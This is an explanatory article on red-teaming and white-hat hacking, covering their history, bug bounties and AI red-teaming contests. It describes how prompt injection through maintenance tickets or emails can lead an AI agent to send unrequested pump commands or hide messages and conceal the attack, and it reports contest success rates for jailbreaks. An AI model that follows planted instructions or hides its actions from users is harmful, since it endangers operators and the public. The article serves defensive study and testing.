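# Red-teaming and white-hat hacking as public tests of AI and critical infrastructure

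## What are red-teaming and white-hat hacking?

Red-teaming means attacking a system as an adversary would, to learn how it fails. A white-hat hacker looks for security flaws in good faith and reports them so that the owner can fix them. The two activities overlap, and some people do both for a living, but red-teaming developed in military planning and white-hat hacking in the computer underground of the 1980s. Organizations now use both to test ordinary software, AI systems such as chatbots, and the computers that support water, electricity and banking services.

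Testers in all these fields use some of the same terms. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent. An exploit is the code or series of steps that takes advantage of it. People who report a vulnerability usually attach a proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the exploit works, because the owner otherwise has trouble telling a real flaw from a guess. Triage is checking incoming reports to decide which are real, new and serious. At a utility, the target may include operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches.

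### Five ways to invite an attack

The oldest commercial arrangement is the penetration test, a contracted, time-limited attempt to break into named systems and list their flaws. People often confuse it with a red-team exercise. According to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events, a red team's inquiry is broader because it examines an organization's people and procedures as well as its technology. For example, a penetration tester might report an out-of-date server, while a red team might phone the help desk, persuade a clerk to reset a password, and report that nobody noticed.

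The other arrangements rely on outsiders. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay them for valid reports of flaws. A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organization's published statement of how outsiders may test its systems and report flaws, usually without pay. In an open competition, an organizer sets a target and a time limit, and entrants attack it for points or prizes.

| Form | Who invites | Who may take part | What counts as success | Who sees the result |
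|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The system's owner, by contract | A hired firm or an in-house team | A list of flaws in the named systems, within the agreed time | The owner, sometimes a regulator or customer |
| Red-team exercise | The organization's leadership, sometimes at a regulator's request | A small team that the organization picks | Reaching a set goal as a real attacker would, and learning whether the defenders notice | Leadership, and the defenders afterwards |
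| Bug bounty | The owner, through an offer of pay | Anyone who accepts the terms, though some programs screen entrants | A valid report of a flaw that nobody has reported before | The owner; others only if the owner agrees |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | The owner, through a published statement | Anyone who keeps to the statement | A report that the owner can confirm and fix | The owner first, often the public after a fix |
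| Open competition | An organizer, with the owner's consent | Anyone who meets the entry rule | Clearing a bar that the organizer set beforehand | Organizer and owner; the public often gets a summary |

All of these tests depend on rules of engagement, the written limits on which systems can be tested, which methods can be used, when testing can happen, and when it must stop. In a contract, the two sides negotiate these limits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a disclosure policy has to state them for testers the organization doesn't know. The policy may also include a safe harbor, a promise not to punish good-faith testers who keep to its conditions.

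### What makes a test public

"Public" can refer to who may take part, whether anyone publishes the findings, or whom the work benefits. A test can be public in one of these ways and private in the others.

Only invited testers can take part in penetration tests and red-team exercises, and the results stay private. These tests are public only in that they benefit the public, and only when the tested system serves the public, as a water company's does. The secrecy is partly deliberate. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, lists leaking findings to outsiders as a typical cause of red-team failure, because decision makers stop trusting a team that leaks.

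A bug bounty is normally open to anyone, with private results. A disclosure policy is also open to anyone, and the findings are often eventually published under coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling the maker about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Open competitions come closest to being fully public, since organizers commonly publish at least the totals.

No form guarantees that the public benefits, however. A company can recruit thousands of volunteers, keep their findings private, and fix only the flaws that embarrass it. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public in such events is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". A project can also become less open over time. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI exercise in autumn 2024 that was open to any US resident aged 18 or over and enrolled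 457 people. The organizers drew participants for the follow-up event only from the 30 highest scorers, and the government body that helped run it has remained anonymous.

### The case for outsiders

Most large organizations already employ testers, but advocates give three reasons to invite outsiders as well: they do not share the builders' assumptions, there are far more of them, and they have no stake in a good result. Kennedy and colleagues cite criticism that in-house AI teams lack diversity and favor the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name. Longpre and colleagues add that a company creates a conflict of interest when it chooses its own evaluators.

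All this is a hypothesis and could be false. If outsiders mostly found what the staff would have found anyway, a company would do better to hire more staff.

Web browsers are an unusually good test because their makers keep long records of who reported what. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examines 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022. Outsiders sent 12,221 of the Chromium reports and 1,837 of the Firefox ones. In both browsers, the paper finds that reports from insiders and outsiders differed significantly in type of weakness, affected component, severity, programming language and release. In Chromium, insiders most often reported errors in which a program reads or writes beyond its allotted memory, while outsiders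 most often reported the use of memory the program had already released.

Chromium's stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use, received flaw reports from 1,297 outsiders. Only 8.6 percent of the flaws in those releases were reported independently more than once. Extra searchers seem to have mostly found new flaws, although repairs also limited the time in which anyone could find the same flaw again.

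This is fair evidence that outsiders complement insiders, but weaker evidence for the usual explanation, that the two groups make different assumptions. The inside reports include the output of Google's and Mozilla's automated tools, and the bounties pay mainly by severity, so tools and incentives may explain part of the difference between what the two groups find. The outsiders' finds also differ from the flaws attackers use. All of the Chromium flaws that attackers are known to have exploited affected stable releases, compared with 79 percent of the outsiders' reports, and the exploited flaws were more often severe. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, and warn that the comparison may not generalize.

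The browser records cannot show whether outsiders are more honest. Bounty hunters are independent of the company but still have an interest in the outcome. They have no reason to flatter the product, but they have a reason to exaggerate a flaw, because more serious flaws earn larger bounties.

### From war games to bounties

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to *Kriegsspiel* ("wargame"), a board game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations in which the red team played the Soviet Union. By 2003 the Defense Science Board was using the term for devil's advocates and independent advisers as well as stand-in enemies, all set up by an organization to challenge its own plans.

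In the 1970s, computer security had its own version of the red team, called the "tiger team", which tried to break into a system to test its security. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it needed to know whether a user with low clearance could reach secret files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the Air Force that no known tiger team had yet failed to break in. He still thought the method questionable, because its results depended heavily on the team's skill, and if a team failed, the only safe conclusion was that nobody knew how secure the system was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that when AI red-teaming finds no risks, this does not show that the risks are low.

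Roger Schell, the officer who had managed Anderson's study, later described his own experience on these teams in *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979). The testers broke into every system within hours or days. On one IBM machine that held confidential procurement data, they asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. The hardest target was Multics, a multi-user system from MIT and Honeywell with the best security design the team had seen. The testers got in and planted a trap door, a hidden bypass of fewer than ten instructions among 100,000, in Honeywell's master copy. Honeywell could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked, and shipped it to every Multics site. When Honeywell corrected all the flaws the team had reported, the corrections introduced a new one, which the testers used to break in again. In *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security*,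 Tom Van Vleck, one of the system's developers, recalls that the team handed him his own password on a slip of paper at a meeting.

Unlike tiger teams, hackers outside government had no official orders, and in the 1980s officials and the press mostly treated them as criminals. Singh and colleagues trace how the distinction between "white hats", who worked openly with companies, and "black hats", who kept their methods secret, shaped the young security industry through the 1990s. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of the hacker group L0pht to testify on the need for better security.

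In October 1995 Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser, offered rewards for bugs in the test version of Navigator 2.0. Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995) lists rewards of up to $1,000 for a severe security bug and company merchandise for lesser ones. Only the first person to find a bug would be rewarded. A spokesperson believed it was the first contest of its kind. Most companies and agencies remained more likely to threaten hackers than to pay them until the early 2010s, when such rewards, known as bug bounties, became standard practice with programs at Google and Facebook.

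The US government followed in 2016 with Hack the Pentagon, a temporary bounty program covering five public websites. HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others, recruited the hackers and triaged their reports. The Department of Defense counted 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, the first of which arrived after 13 minutes. It accepted 138 reports as valid and unique, or about one in nine. The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers. Defense Secretary Ash Carter said the usual outside audit costs more than $1 million, according to the news story *'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws* (2016).

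The US Digital Service (USDS), a government technology unit, helped run the pilot. USDS's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* reports that earlier penetration tests had missed all 138 flaws. This is the most relevant finding for the outsider hypothesis, though any second look might have turned up some of the flaws. The savings are less certain. The $1 million was the department's own estimate, and the $150,000 was the contract price, which probably leaves out the time of the staff who stood by to make repairs. The sites were also public web pages, not the military's critical networks. Still, the pilot persuaded the department to plan more bounties and draft a disclosure policy, so that hackers would have a lawful way to report flaws when no bounty was running.

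### How AI developers changed the word

AI developers took up red-teaming in earnest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes how quickly it became a normal step in building generative AI systems, which produce text or images on request. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted a mass red-teaming exercise on chatbots.

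The aim of red-teaming broadened when it was applied to AI. A security red team tries to break into a system, but a language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, can fail without a break-in, for example by answering a user's request with instructions for a crime or a stranger's private details. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, made this wider meaning policy by defining AI red-teaming as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, including "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

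The most familiar technique is the jailbreak, an input that gets an AI model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system wrongly follows it as an instruction. This is more dangerous when the system is an AI agent, which can use tools to take actions such as sending messages or running code. An agent that follows an instruction planted in an email might forward its owner's files to a stranger, in which case its harmful output is also a security breach.

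Some security professionals dislike the broader use of "red-teaming". One told Singh and colleagues that his community gets "really salty" when people apply the term to tests for fairness or ethics. CSET (2024), a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that at DEF CON in 2024 "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing a model by typing prompts into it. Attacks on the surrounding software counted as something else, and CSET warned that neither kind of test can replace the other. Majumdar and colleagues make the opposite complaint, arguing that AI developers concentrate on the model and have lost the older habit of questioning the whole plan, including whether to build the system at all. Both complaints are reasonable, because the term now covers more kinds of failure than it did in computer security, but the people who use it often examine a smaller part of the system.

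Methods are unsettled too. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites a finding by the Software Engineering Institute, a US research center, that security red-teaming has mature frameworks for imitating attackers and reporting results, while work on generative AI remains fragmented. Automation adds to the confusion because, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, a program that sends thousands of prompts to a model looks much like an ordinary safety benchmark.

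The wider meaning makes it harder to judge whether a test has succeeded. A tester who prints the password file has succeeded, but people disagree about what counts as a harmful answer, and a model may answer the same question differently a minute later. The organizers of the 2024 DEF CON competition defined a flaw as behavior that significantly violated the model card, the developer's document on how the model should behave. Entrants had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad output. Even so, a team of judges spent the whole weekend evaluating the submissions by hand.

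## How does an outside tester find a flaw in an AI system?

An AI system consists of a language model and everything an organization builds around it, so an outside tester normally starts by listing the system's parts.

Suppose a town's water utility runs an AI assistant that reads maintenance tickets. Staff, contractors and customers file the tickets through a web form, and each morning an operator asks the assistant to summarize the new ones. The assistant can also request changes to a pump's speed or schedule. It has the same parts as most AI agents.

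### The layers

| Layer | In the water utility's assistant | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A language model rented from an AI company | A jailbreak works on it, or it states something false with confidence |
| Instructions and data | The utility's standing instructions, the operator's question, the tickets, the pump manuals | Prompt injection, for example through a ticket |
| Tools and permissions | A function that sends pump requests | The assistant can do more than its job requires |
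| Surrounding software | The web form, the login, the ticket database, the link to pump control | Ordinary security bugs, such as a form that lets a stranger file a ticket under an employee's name |
| People | The operators who read summaries and approve requests | Operators stop checking because the assistant is usually right |

Serious failures tend to involve several layers of a system. A planted instruction about a pump does little harm if the assistant can't control the pump, and a careful operator may catch a bad request that the software lets through. Majumdar and colleagues divide an AI system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want a red team in each. Outside testers usually see only the finished system, and often have to infer its standing instructions and permissions from how it behaves.

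### How a ticket becomes a command

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker gives an AI assistant malicious instructions, either directly by typing them to the assistant or indirectly by planting them in something the assistant reads. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists tickets, documents, web pages and tool results among the possible carriers for indirect attacks.

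At the water utility, this could begin when the operator asks for the morning summary. The software fetches the new tickets and combines them with the utility's instructions and the operator's question into one stretch of text, which the model receives as input. Labels may mark the source of each part, and the model is trained to follow them, but nothing guarantees that it will. If a ticket contains a passage worded like a work order, the model may treat the passage as part of its task and call the pump function. Pump control then receives a well-formed request from an authorized sender, while the operator reads an ordinary summary of leaks and broken valves.

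The request is hard to spot because changing pumps is part of the assistant's job. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking contest designed on the same principle. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

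### The testing loop

The tester first defines the forbidden outcome in terms that can be checked against a log, such as "the assistant sends a pump request that no operator asked for" rather than "the assistant behaves unsafely." For most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had taken the specified action and a language model to score the agent's visible answer on points such as whether it concealed the attack. The rules of engagement are also set at this stage. For the water utility, they would confine the tester to a copy of the system with simulated pumps.

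The tester next lists everything the assistant reads and who can write it. A ticket has a title, a description, and perhaps a photo and the name of a contractor's firm, and an outsider may control all of them. The pump manuals matter less if only staff can edit them. In the contest, the planted text appeared in places such as message and review fields, code comments and web page advertisements.

The tester then forms a hypothesis about why the assistant might fail, for example that it gives more weight to text laid out like an internal procedure than to a plain complaint. Testers can draw many such ideas from earlier contests. Dziemian and colleagues sorted their entrants' attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, text that imitates the model's own reasoning, worked in only 4.3 percent of attempts.

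The first probe can be a harmless ticket with an instruction to change only the layout of the summary. If the layout changes, the assistant follows instructions in tickets, and the tester can move on to the simulated pump. If nothing happens, the tester changes the field, the length, the tone or the operator's question, one at a time. If several changed at once and the probe worked, the tester might not know why.

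The tester then has to reproduce a successful attack, because a model's output is partly random. To do this, the tester resets the system and files the same ticket again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, many failed on the same model they had worked on before. On the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to break, at least half worked again.

Repetition also gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack gets the forbidden result. If 6 out of 50 identical tickets lead to a pump request, the rate is 12 percent. A careful tester also files 50 ordinary tickets, since an assistant that sometimes changes pumps for no reason has a different fault. The rate depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 conversations, or 3.2 percent. But entrants could see the response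 before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and the rate was 12.8 percent of the 67,634 attacks they submitted. An attacker who can keep trying is also much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7 percent for one strong attack on that model and 63 percent for 100 attempts.

Finally, the tester writes a report that lets the utility's staff repeat the attack. It needs the exact ticket, the model's version and settings, the number of tries and successes, and the log entry for the pump request. It should also include the instructions the tester worked from, because these affect what a tester finds. After the utility fixes the flaw, the tester goes through the loop again, partly to check whether the fix has created a new one.

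### Fixing what nobody can patch

An ordinary software bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the same steps, and a programmer can find the lines of code responsible. The water assistant's flaw appears 12 percent of the time and comes from billions of numbers that the AI company set by training. No one can pick out the few that make the model follow tickets.

The AI company can train the model on examples of the attack, and the utility can screen tickets for suspicious wording. Both measures depend on new attacks resembling old ones. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. Switching to another company's model may not help either, because some attacks work on many models.

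The utility can still prevent the harm by changing the other layers. The surest way is to remove the pump function, so that the assistant can only draft a request for an operator to send. If the utility wants to keep the function, ordinary code in pump control can reject any request outside a fixed safe range, whatever text the model has read. The software can also switch the function off while the assistant reads tickets from outsiders. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs like these, which limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text out of its decisions about what to do next.

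Human confirmation is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because an operator who approves forty requests a day will probably stop reading them, and the assistant's explanation may be misleading. When injections got Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action, its visible answer also met the contest's criteria, which included concealing the attack, about 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The confirmation screen should therefore show the logged request and the ticket that preceded it, but not the assistant's explanation of why the change is needed.

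Better models do not remove the need for such limits. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to hack an AI assistant failed. He believes training has made injection much harder, but he would still not deploy a system where one injection could do irreversible damage. In a water system, such damage would include a burst main.

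### The 2025 baseline

The largest early evidence on how often agents fail comes from Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon computer scientists. It runs the Arena, a website where people attack AI models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held there from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the contest with AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

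The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a policy the agent had to follow and a goal for the attacker. One agent was a medical clerk that was not allowed to reveal another patient's records. Another sold insulin and was forbidden to charge more than $35 a vial. Entrants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and experts from the UK and US government institutes heard appeals. Prizes totaled $171,800.

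Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and none was safe in any of the target behaviors. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7 percent of the time and indirect ones 27.1 percent. For forbidden actions, which would include an unwanted pump request, the rates were 4.2 percent and 36.8 percent. These rates are higher than the 3.4 percent implied by the totals, probably because the paper divides successes by user sessions, and one session could contain many attempts.

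The organizers then reran successful attacks on other models. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses, and attacks that had beaten the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the contest, that 15 to 50 percent of attacks carried over to other models. Some attacks were close to universal. One let an attacker keep the same wording and swap in a new harmful request, and it worked for 58 percent of the behaviors tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

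More capable models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but its resistance to attack did not improve in proportion. A utility in 2025 therefore could not have made its AI system secure just by buying the most capable model available.

### The 2026 contests

Dziemian and colleagues describe Gray Swan's smaller, stricter successor to the 2025 contest. It covered only indirect injection, and in most scenarios an attack had to cause the harmful action and also hide itself from the user. All 13 models failed at least once, but at very different rates. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts and for 13 of the 37 behaviors in the final count, compared with 8.5 percent of attempts and all 37 behaviors for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

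The organizers took 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44 to 81 percent worked, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The paper suggests that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while cruder tricks are enough to break the others. The sample of 44 is small, and entrants could adapt what had worked on one model for use on another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Still, the pattern matches the 2025 results. A tester who practices on a weak model will learn little about a strong one, so the water utility should have the tester attack the model it runs.

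The rates do not predict how often real attacks succeed. Entrants saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. Someone attacking the water utility would have to find out the name of the pump function and how operators phrase their questions. But entrants had only one turn to plant their text, while a real attacker could file a new ticket every day.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena for AI agents. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money. Gray Swan's *Latest News* describes the new site as easier to use for people of all backgrounds. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of Gray Swan's test results, covers a contest that ran from November 16 to 27.

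| | Spring 2025 contest | Dziemian and colleagues, 2026 | November 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants | Almost 2,000 | 464 | 4,508 |
| Models | 22 | 13 | 26 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 conversations | 5.7 million messages |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 | 157,308 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4 percent | 3.2 percent | 2.8 percent |

The bottom row cannot show how much models have improved, because the models, the tasks and the unit of counting all changed between contests, and entrants choose where to spend their effort. Comparisons within one contest are more useful. In November 2026, entrants broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3 percent of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4 percent, nearly forty times as often.

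### How current models fare

Other tests from 2026 also show wide differences between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. In Gray Swan's own jailbreak tests, which include the models released in November, an attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9 percent chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2 percent chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

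Jailbreaks matter less to the water utility than indirect injection, which is still the easier way in. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI generated the direct attacks with an automated attacker that it also uses to make its models more robust, so the 0.05 percent figure may not hold against an attacker whose style is new to the model.

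Buyers cannot easily compare how well suppliers' systems resist injection attacks. VentureBeat examined what four companies had published by mid-2026. Anthropic reported injection results for four kinds of agent use and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google published no injection results. Anthropic was still using the attacks collected in 2025 when it tested Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026.

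### People and automated attackers

Researchers have automated most of the testing loop. In a common design, one language model writes an attack, the target responds, another model scores the response, and the first model uses the score to write a better attack. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 published exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and reports 22,500 new automated attacks. The attacking model's first drafts failed, so the team had to add the cycle of scoring and rewriting. They also had to turn off the model's reasoning, because it refused to attack when it reasoned.

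A program can try a thousand wordings in every field of a ticket and repeat them all each time the AI company updates its model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) makes this the main argument for automation. OpenAI says its existing red-teaming could not keep up with its models, which had already mastered the commonly used robustness tests. It therefore trained GPT-Red, a model that learns to attack through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing.

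Fixed tests go out of date because real attackers adapt. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends contests with human entrants, who also adapt.

The contests offer some support for this, though only a few people seem to have the talent. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with little change. Four of the five came from one entrant each. The largest, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In November 2026 only 1,179 of the 4,508 entrants broke anything. This does not prove that a program could not have found the same families. People also repeat themselves, and the largest family consists of 63 nearly identical attacks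 by one person.

Automated attackers also differ in quality, so a utility that buys such a service needs to know how good it is. *GreyZone* (2026) compares four services on 46 scenarios in real agent applications. Its case studies check the application's own records for whether the violation took place, which guards against overstated reports of success from a service.

At the water utility, a person should test the system before a program does. A person might notice that contractors can edit a ticket after a supervisor has approved it, which no list of prompts would reveal. A program can then try thousands of wordings in that ticket field. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human testers frequently state what they must not do, while instructions for automated attackers often assert that no ethical constraints apply. The program therefore needs firmer limits than the person,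 and should run only on a copy of the system that has no connection to a real pump.

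## What have public red-teaming exercises on AI found?

The Gray Swan contests reward people who are already good at attacking AI agents. Since 2023, nonprofits and government agencies have also run exercises for a wider range of testers, including students, linguists and lawyers. The organizers hoped these testers would notice failures that a company's own specialists overlook. The testers found many failures, but showing that specialists would have missed them is much harder.

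### DEF CON, August 2023

The first large exercise was the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON in Las Vegas. Two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, ran it with the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, supplied models. *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organizers' announcement on Business Wire, gives exact totals of 2,244 people, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages over two and a half days.

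Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 tasks as possible, without knowing which company's model was answering. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list tasks such as extracting a hidden credit card number, getting the model to do a calculation wrong, and getting it to claim that it was human. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and judges awarded points.

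The easiest task was getting a model to make a mathematical error. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76 percent of the submissions for faulty math, 61 percent for invented geography and 45 percent for false legal information. Participants had much more trouble getting chatbots to break their own rules. The high acceptance rates are therefore better evidence of unreliable models than of weak safeguards, since a tester doesn't have to get past a refusal to get a wrong sum. The results are also from 2023, when models were far worse at math than they are now.

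The overall success rate is uncertain. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that users manipulated a model into breaking its rules or revealing sensitive information in 2,702 conversations, or 15.5 percent. ITPro Today reports that 2,702 was the number of submissions and that judges rejected many of them. If so, the success rate was below 15.5 percent.

### Why plain questions worked

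The organizers published their findings in 2024. According to the extracts in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary skilled use of a chatbot. Asking the model to play a role or write a story worked well, as did sounding like an authority.

CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that Peyton Kennedy repeatedly told a model that he was a historian with a PhD and that the First Amendment includes a "right to violence", until the model agreed. The article also reports that his father, a security consultant, asked a model for every 16-digit number it had. When it answered that there were too many, he asked for the ones beginning with 4147 and received what looked like Visa card numbers.

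Developers can train a model to refuse technical tricks, such as strings of strange characters, because these look like attacks. Attacks framed as requests for stories are harder to block because they look the same as requests from novelists, whom developers want the model to help.

This also means that people can cause the same failures by accident. Users tell a chatbot about their background and opinions, which they rarely do with a search engine. The organizers note that this resembles social engineering, in which hackers manipulate people through conversation. If someone confidently explains a mistaken belief, the chatbot may confirm it, even though the user wasn't trying to test it. When users were aggressive, however, the models mostly matched their tone and did not escalate.

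Experience in hacking helped less than some participants expected. A security researcher who had spent 20 years in capture-the-flag contests, where entrants race to find hidden pieces of text, told CyberScoop that he struggled. An 11-year-old got detailed directions to a nonexistent volcano, but that task was rated for beginners, and the overall winner was a Stanford computer science student who specialized in AI.

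Outsiders can't tell what the companies did with the results. The White House had to persuade the companies to take part, and Sven Cattell, the founder of the AI Village, said the agreements with them were "more constraining than I'd like". The organizers released the conversations to researchers without company labels. Researchers could use the data to build benchmarks, but they could not trace a flaw to a company and check whether it had been fixed. Some models also ran behind extra safety filters, while at least one had few or no safeguards.

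### From single prompts to flaw reports

The organizers of the 2024 sequel changed the task. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants attacked one model, OLMo from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, which was paired with a filter called WildGuard. They filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. To earn the larger prizes, they had to show that the model systematically violated its model card.

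Suppose a model card states that the model refuses at least 95 percent of toxic questions about minority groups. A single toxic answer is compatible with that claim, because the model may answer up to one such question in twenty. To disprove the claim, a tester has to ask many questions of the same kind and show that the refusal rate is clearly below 95 percent. Farley, another participant, also concluded after the first day that challenging the card's statistics required generating more data and using simple math.

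Most entrants arrived with single jailbreaks, and the judges rejected most submissions at the first check. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Entrants then produced so many jailbreaks that the judges had stopped paying for them by evening. The rejections and the rule change frustrated one security engineer, but he carried on and won $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the small early payments. They recommend that companies reward single prompts, within limits, while aiming for systematic flaws.

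Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for best single submission, writes in a CSET post that he also began with a jailbreak. After talking to an organizer, he realized that the target was the model card, which made broad claims about what OLMo could do and did not mention legal advice. He asked OLMo to summarize laws that did not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation" in food trucks, and it described the bill and gave it a number. He first submitted eight prompts of this kind, but the judges wanted 20 before considering the larger award.

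During the event, the Allen Institute's panel changed the model card to rule out using OLMo for legal advice. This is the best-documented fix from any of these exercises, but it changed only the card, not the model. OLMo could still invent a law when answering someone who had not read the card. The panel also learned of jailbreaks it had not accounted for, and it expected this knowledge to help with the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

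The reports also led the panel to a mistake in its own setup. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software should have inserted a fixed refusal, but it instead prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, and participants had no way of knowing about it. Some of their findings therefore resulted from how the organizers had connected the two models.

### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans

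In autumn 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, piloted a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Humane Intelligence organized the public red-teaming, and 457 people enrolled. They attacked a TV guide meant to avoid spoilers, a meal planner meant to respect dietary needs, and a travel guide meant to stick to facts.

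These tasks stood in for more serious ones. NIST (2025) told testers that a spoiler represented private, proprietary or dangerous information, and an invented landmark represented any falsehood an AI system states with confidence. An application also failed if it withheld information it was allowed to give, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

The pilot covered seven applications from five organizations, according to NIST's report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. NIST tested the applications with a fixed script of prompts, with red-teamers, and with people who used them normally. It combined annotators' judgments and testers' impressions into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. It published three examples.

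| Application | Fixed script | Red-teaming | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel guide | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Of the three applications in NIST's pilot, only the travel guide did worst in red-teaming. The meal planner did worst on eight scripted prompts, including questions about nut allergies and celiac disease, and would have looked about half as risky from red-teaming alone. The TV guide did worst in normal use, but this reflects users' impressions. Annotators scored its red-team and normal conversations almost the same, at 3.75 and 3.58. Three examples from a pilot cannot establish a pattern, but they are a reason to combine red-teaming with other tests.

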